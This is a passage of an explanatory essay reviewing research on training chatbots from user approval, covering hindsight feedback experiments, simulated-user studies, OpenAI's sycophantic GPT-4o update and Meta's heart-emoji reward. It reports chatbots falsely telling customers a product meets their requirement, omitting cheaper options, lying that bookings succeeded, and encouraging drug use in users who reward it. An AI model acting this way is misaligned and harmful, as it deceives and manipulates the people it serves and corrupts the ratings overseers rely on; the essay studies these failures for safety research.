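In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest television that has it. Set A costs $1,860 and has 8K, B costs $1,010 and has no listed resolution, and C costs $1,438 and has 8K. Only the chatbot can read these details. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a set without 8K is worth −1. Buying a set with 8K is worth the price of the cheapest such set divided by the price paid. If B lacks 8K, C is therefore worth 1 and A about 0.77.

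The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. At that moment the customer expected a value of 1 and had good reason to give a high rating, though the set might well be worth −1. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

Liang and colleagues built three such settings, for shopping, restaurants and online courses. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and compared the chatbots. The table shows the shopping results for Llama 2 7B, with both ratings and values on a scale from −1 to 1. Customers in the hindsight condition learned only whether the item they bought met their requirement.

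| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, even though they would have been much better off buying nothing. PPO harmed customers more than DPO did, perhaps because it kept generating new answers and rewarding those that got the best ratings. The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own model simulated them for PPO, the true value was still 0.12. Mistakes in the simulation add noise, but the chatbot can't exploit them by changing what it tells the customer.

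### What 200 shoppers thought

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, using two versions of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO. Each person had one shopping task, chose from a few fixed questions to ask the chatbot, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it.

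| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared only the first ratings would have found no difference between the two chatbots. But those ratings correlated with the true value of the purchase only for the chatbot trained with hindsight. Training the other chatbot on immediate feedback made approval the target, so approval was no longer a useful measure of that chatbot's quality.

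The difference in true value is more than five times its standard error if we treat each person as an independent observation. But there were only ten shopping tasks, and everyone read answers the chatbots had written in advance, so the sample is less varied than 200 people would suggest. The purchases were also imaginary, and deception was unusually easy because only the chatbot knew the products.

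Even users who rate an answer after seeing the outcome can't penalize an omission they never discover. In another example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain.

CToM's unit tests work somewhat like hindsight, because they judge a program by what it does, but its forecasts predict the user's immediate reaction. An assistant could instead forecast what the user will say after using the answer. In the sales example, the user might say, "The finance director pointed out that we're still down by a quarter." But the assistant would write this forecast after reading its own draft, and if it had mistakenly concluded that sales had recovered, it would probably predict a happy board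 meeting. RLHS avoids this problem by keeping the chatbot's claims out of its prediction of the facts, and a forecasting assistant would need a similar separation.

### Flattery learned from users' reactions

Simulations had already shown the danger of training on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behavior in users who would reward it for doing so. It did this even when only 2% of users would reward it, and still behaved well with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy often found no change. Filtering out the worst conversations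 sometimes helped, but in the booking task it led the model to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them.

The model had to use clues in the conversation to tell these users apart, though nobody trained it to forecast their replies. An assistant that forecast individual users more accurately might target users this way more easily, if its reward favored doing so.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI changed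 several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The other case is closer to forecasting. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users of Meta's assistant would give an answer a heart emoji, and used its predictions as part of the reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

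In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts, up from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score, given by a model trained on expert ratings, fell by 16%. It also ended about half as many answers with a follow-up question and said "bye" nearly four times as often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts and lost only about 4% in helpfulness, so the trade-off depends a good deal on the weight given to approval.

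A more accurate predictor of approval probably wouldn't have solved the problem, because if people like being agreed with, a better model of their preferences will include that one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, attributing sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to a failure to model them.

### What nobody has measured in a forecasting assistant

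Unlike CToM, all these experiments made approval part of the reward. They are good evidence against replacing CToM's task score with user ratings, but much weaker evidence that forecasting replies causes flattery. Even Meta's assistant made no forecasts when it talked to users, because Meta used the predictor only during training.

No experiment covered here measures flattery in an assistant that forecasts the user's reply and revises its answer before sending it. Zeng and colleagues report no such measure for CToM, and its gains on competitive SOTOPIA tasks show only that forecasts can serve an agent's own goals. Gong and colleagues found lower ethics ratings in models trained on theory-of-mind stories, but that is a different kind of training. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) links modelling users to flattering them more directly, although it studies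 assumptions about the user rather than forecasts of a reply. The assumptions that models stated when asked correlated with sycophancy, and changing the models' internal representations of those assumptions reduced it.

CToM would be unusually easy to test because it keeps its discarded drafts. Researchers could give it simulated users with false beliefs and count how often a correction in the first draft is missing from the final answer. A control would replace each predicted complaint with a bare request for another draft. If 30 of 100 corrections disappeared with the predicted complaints and 10 with the bare requests, the content of the complaints would account for about 20 of the losses. The same test could show whether instructions to change position only for a good reason, like Naveed and Fain's, help preserve corrections. The simulator would have to defend its false beliefs as real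 people do, which GPT-6 Luna often fails to do.

In a trial with people, satisfaction ratings could hide the problem. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini and another 198 revise emails using its feedback. People rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. The emails they revised with it were not significantly better or worse. The two versions told to flatter didn't get significantly higher ratings than the version with no special instructions, so extra flattery may do little to raise an assistant's ratings. But if CToM's forecasts made it drop unwelcome corrections, people might well prefer it for that reason, so a trial would also have to check whether its answers were true.
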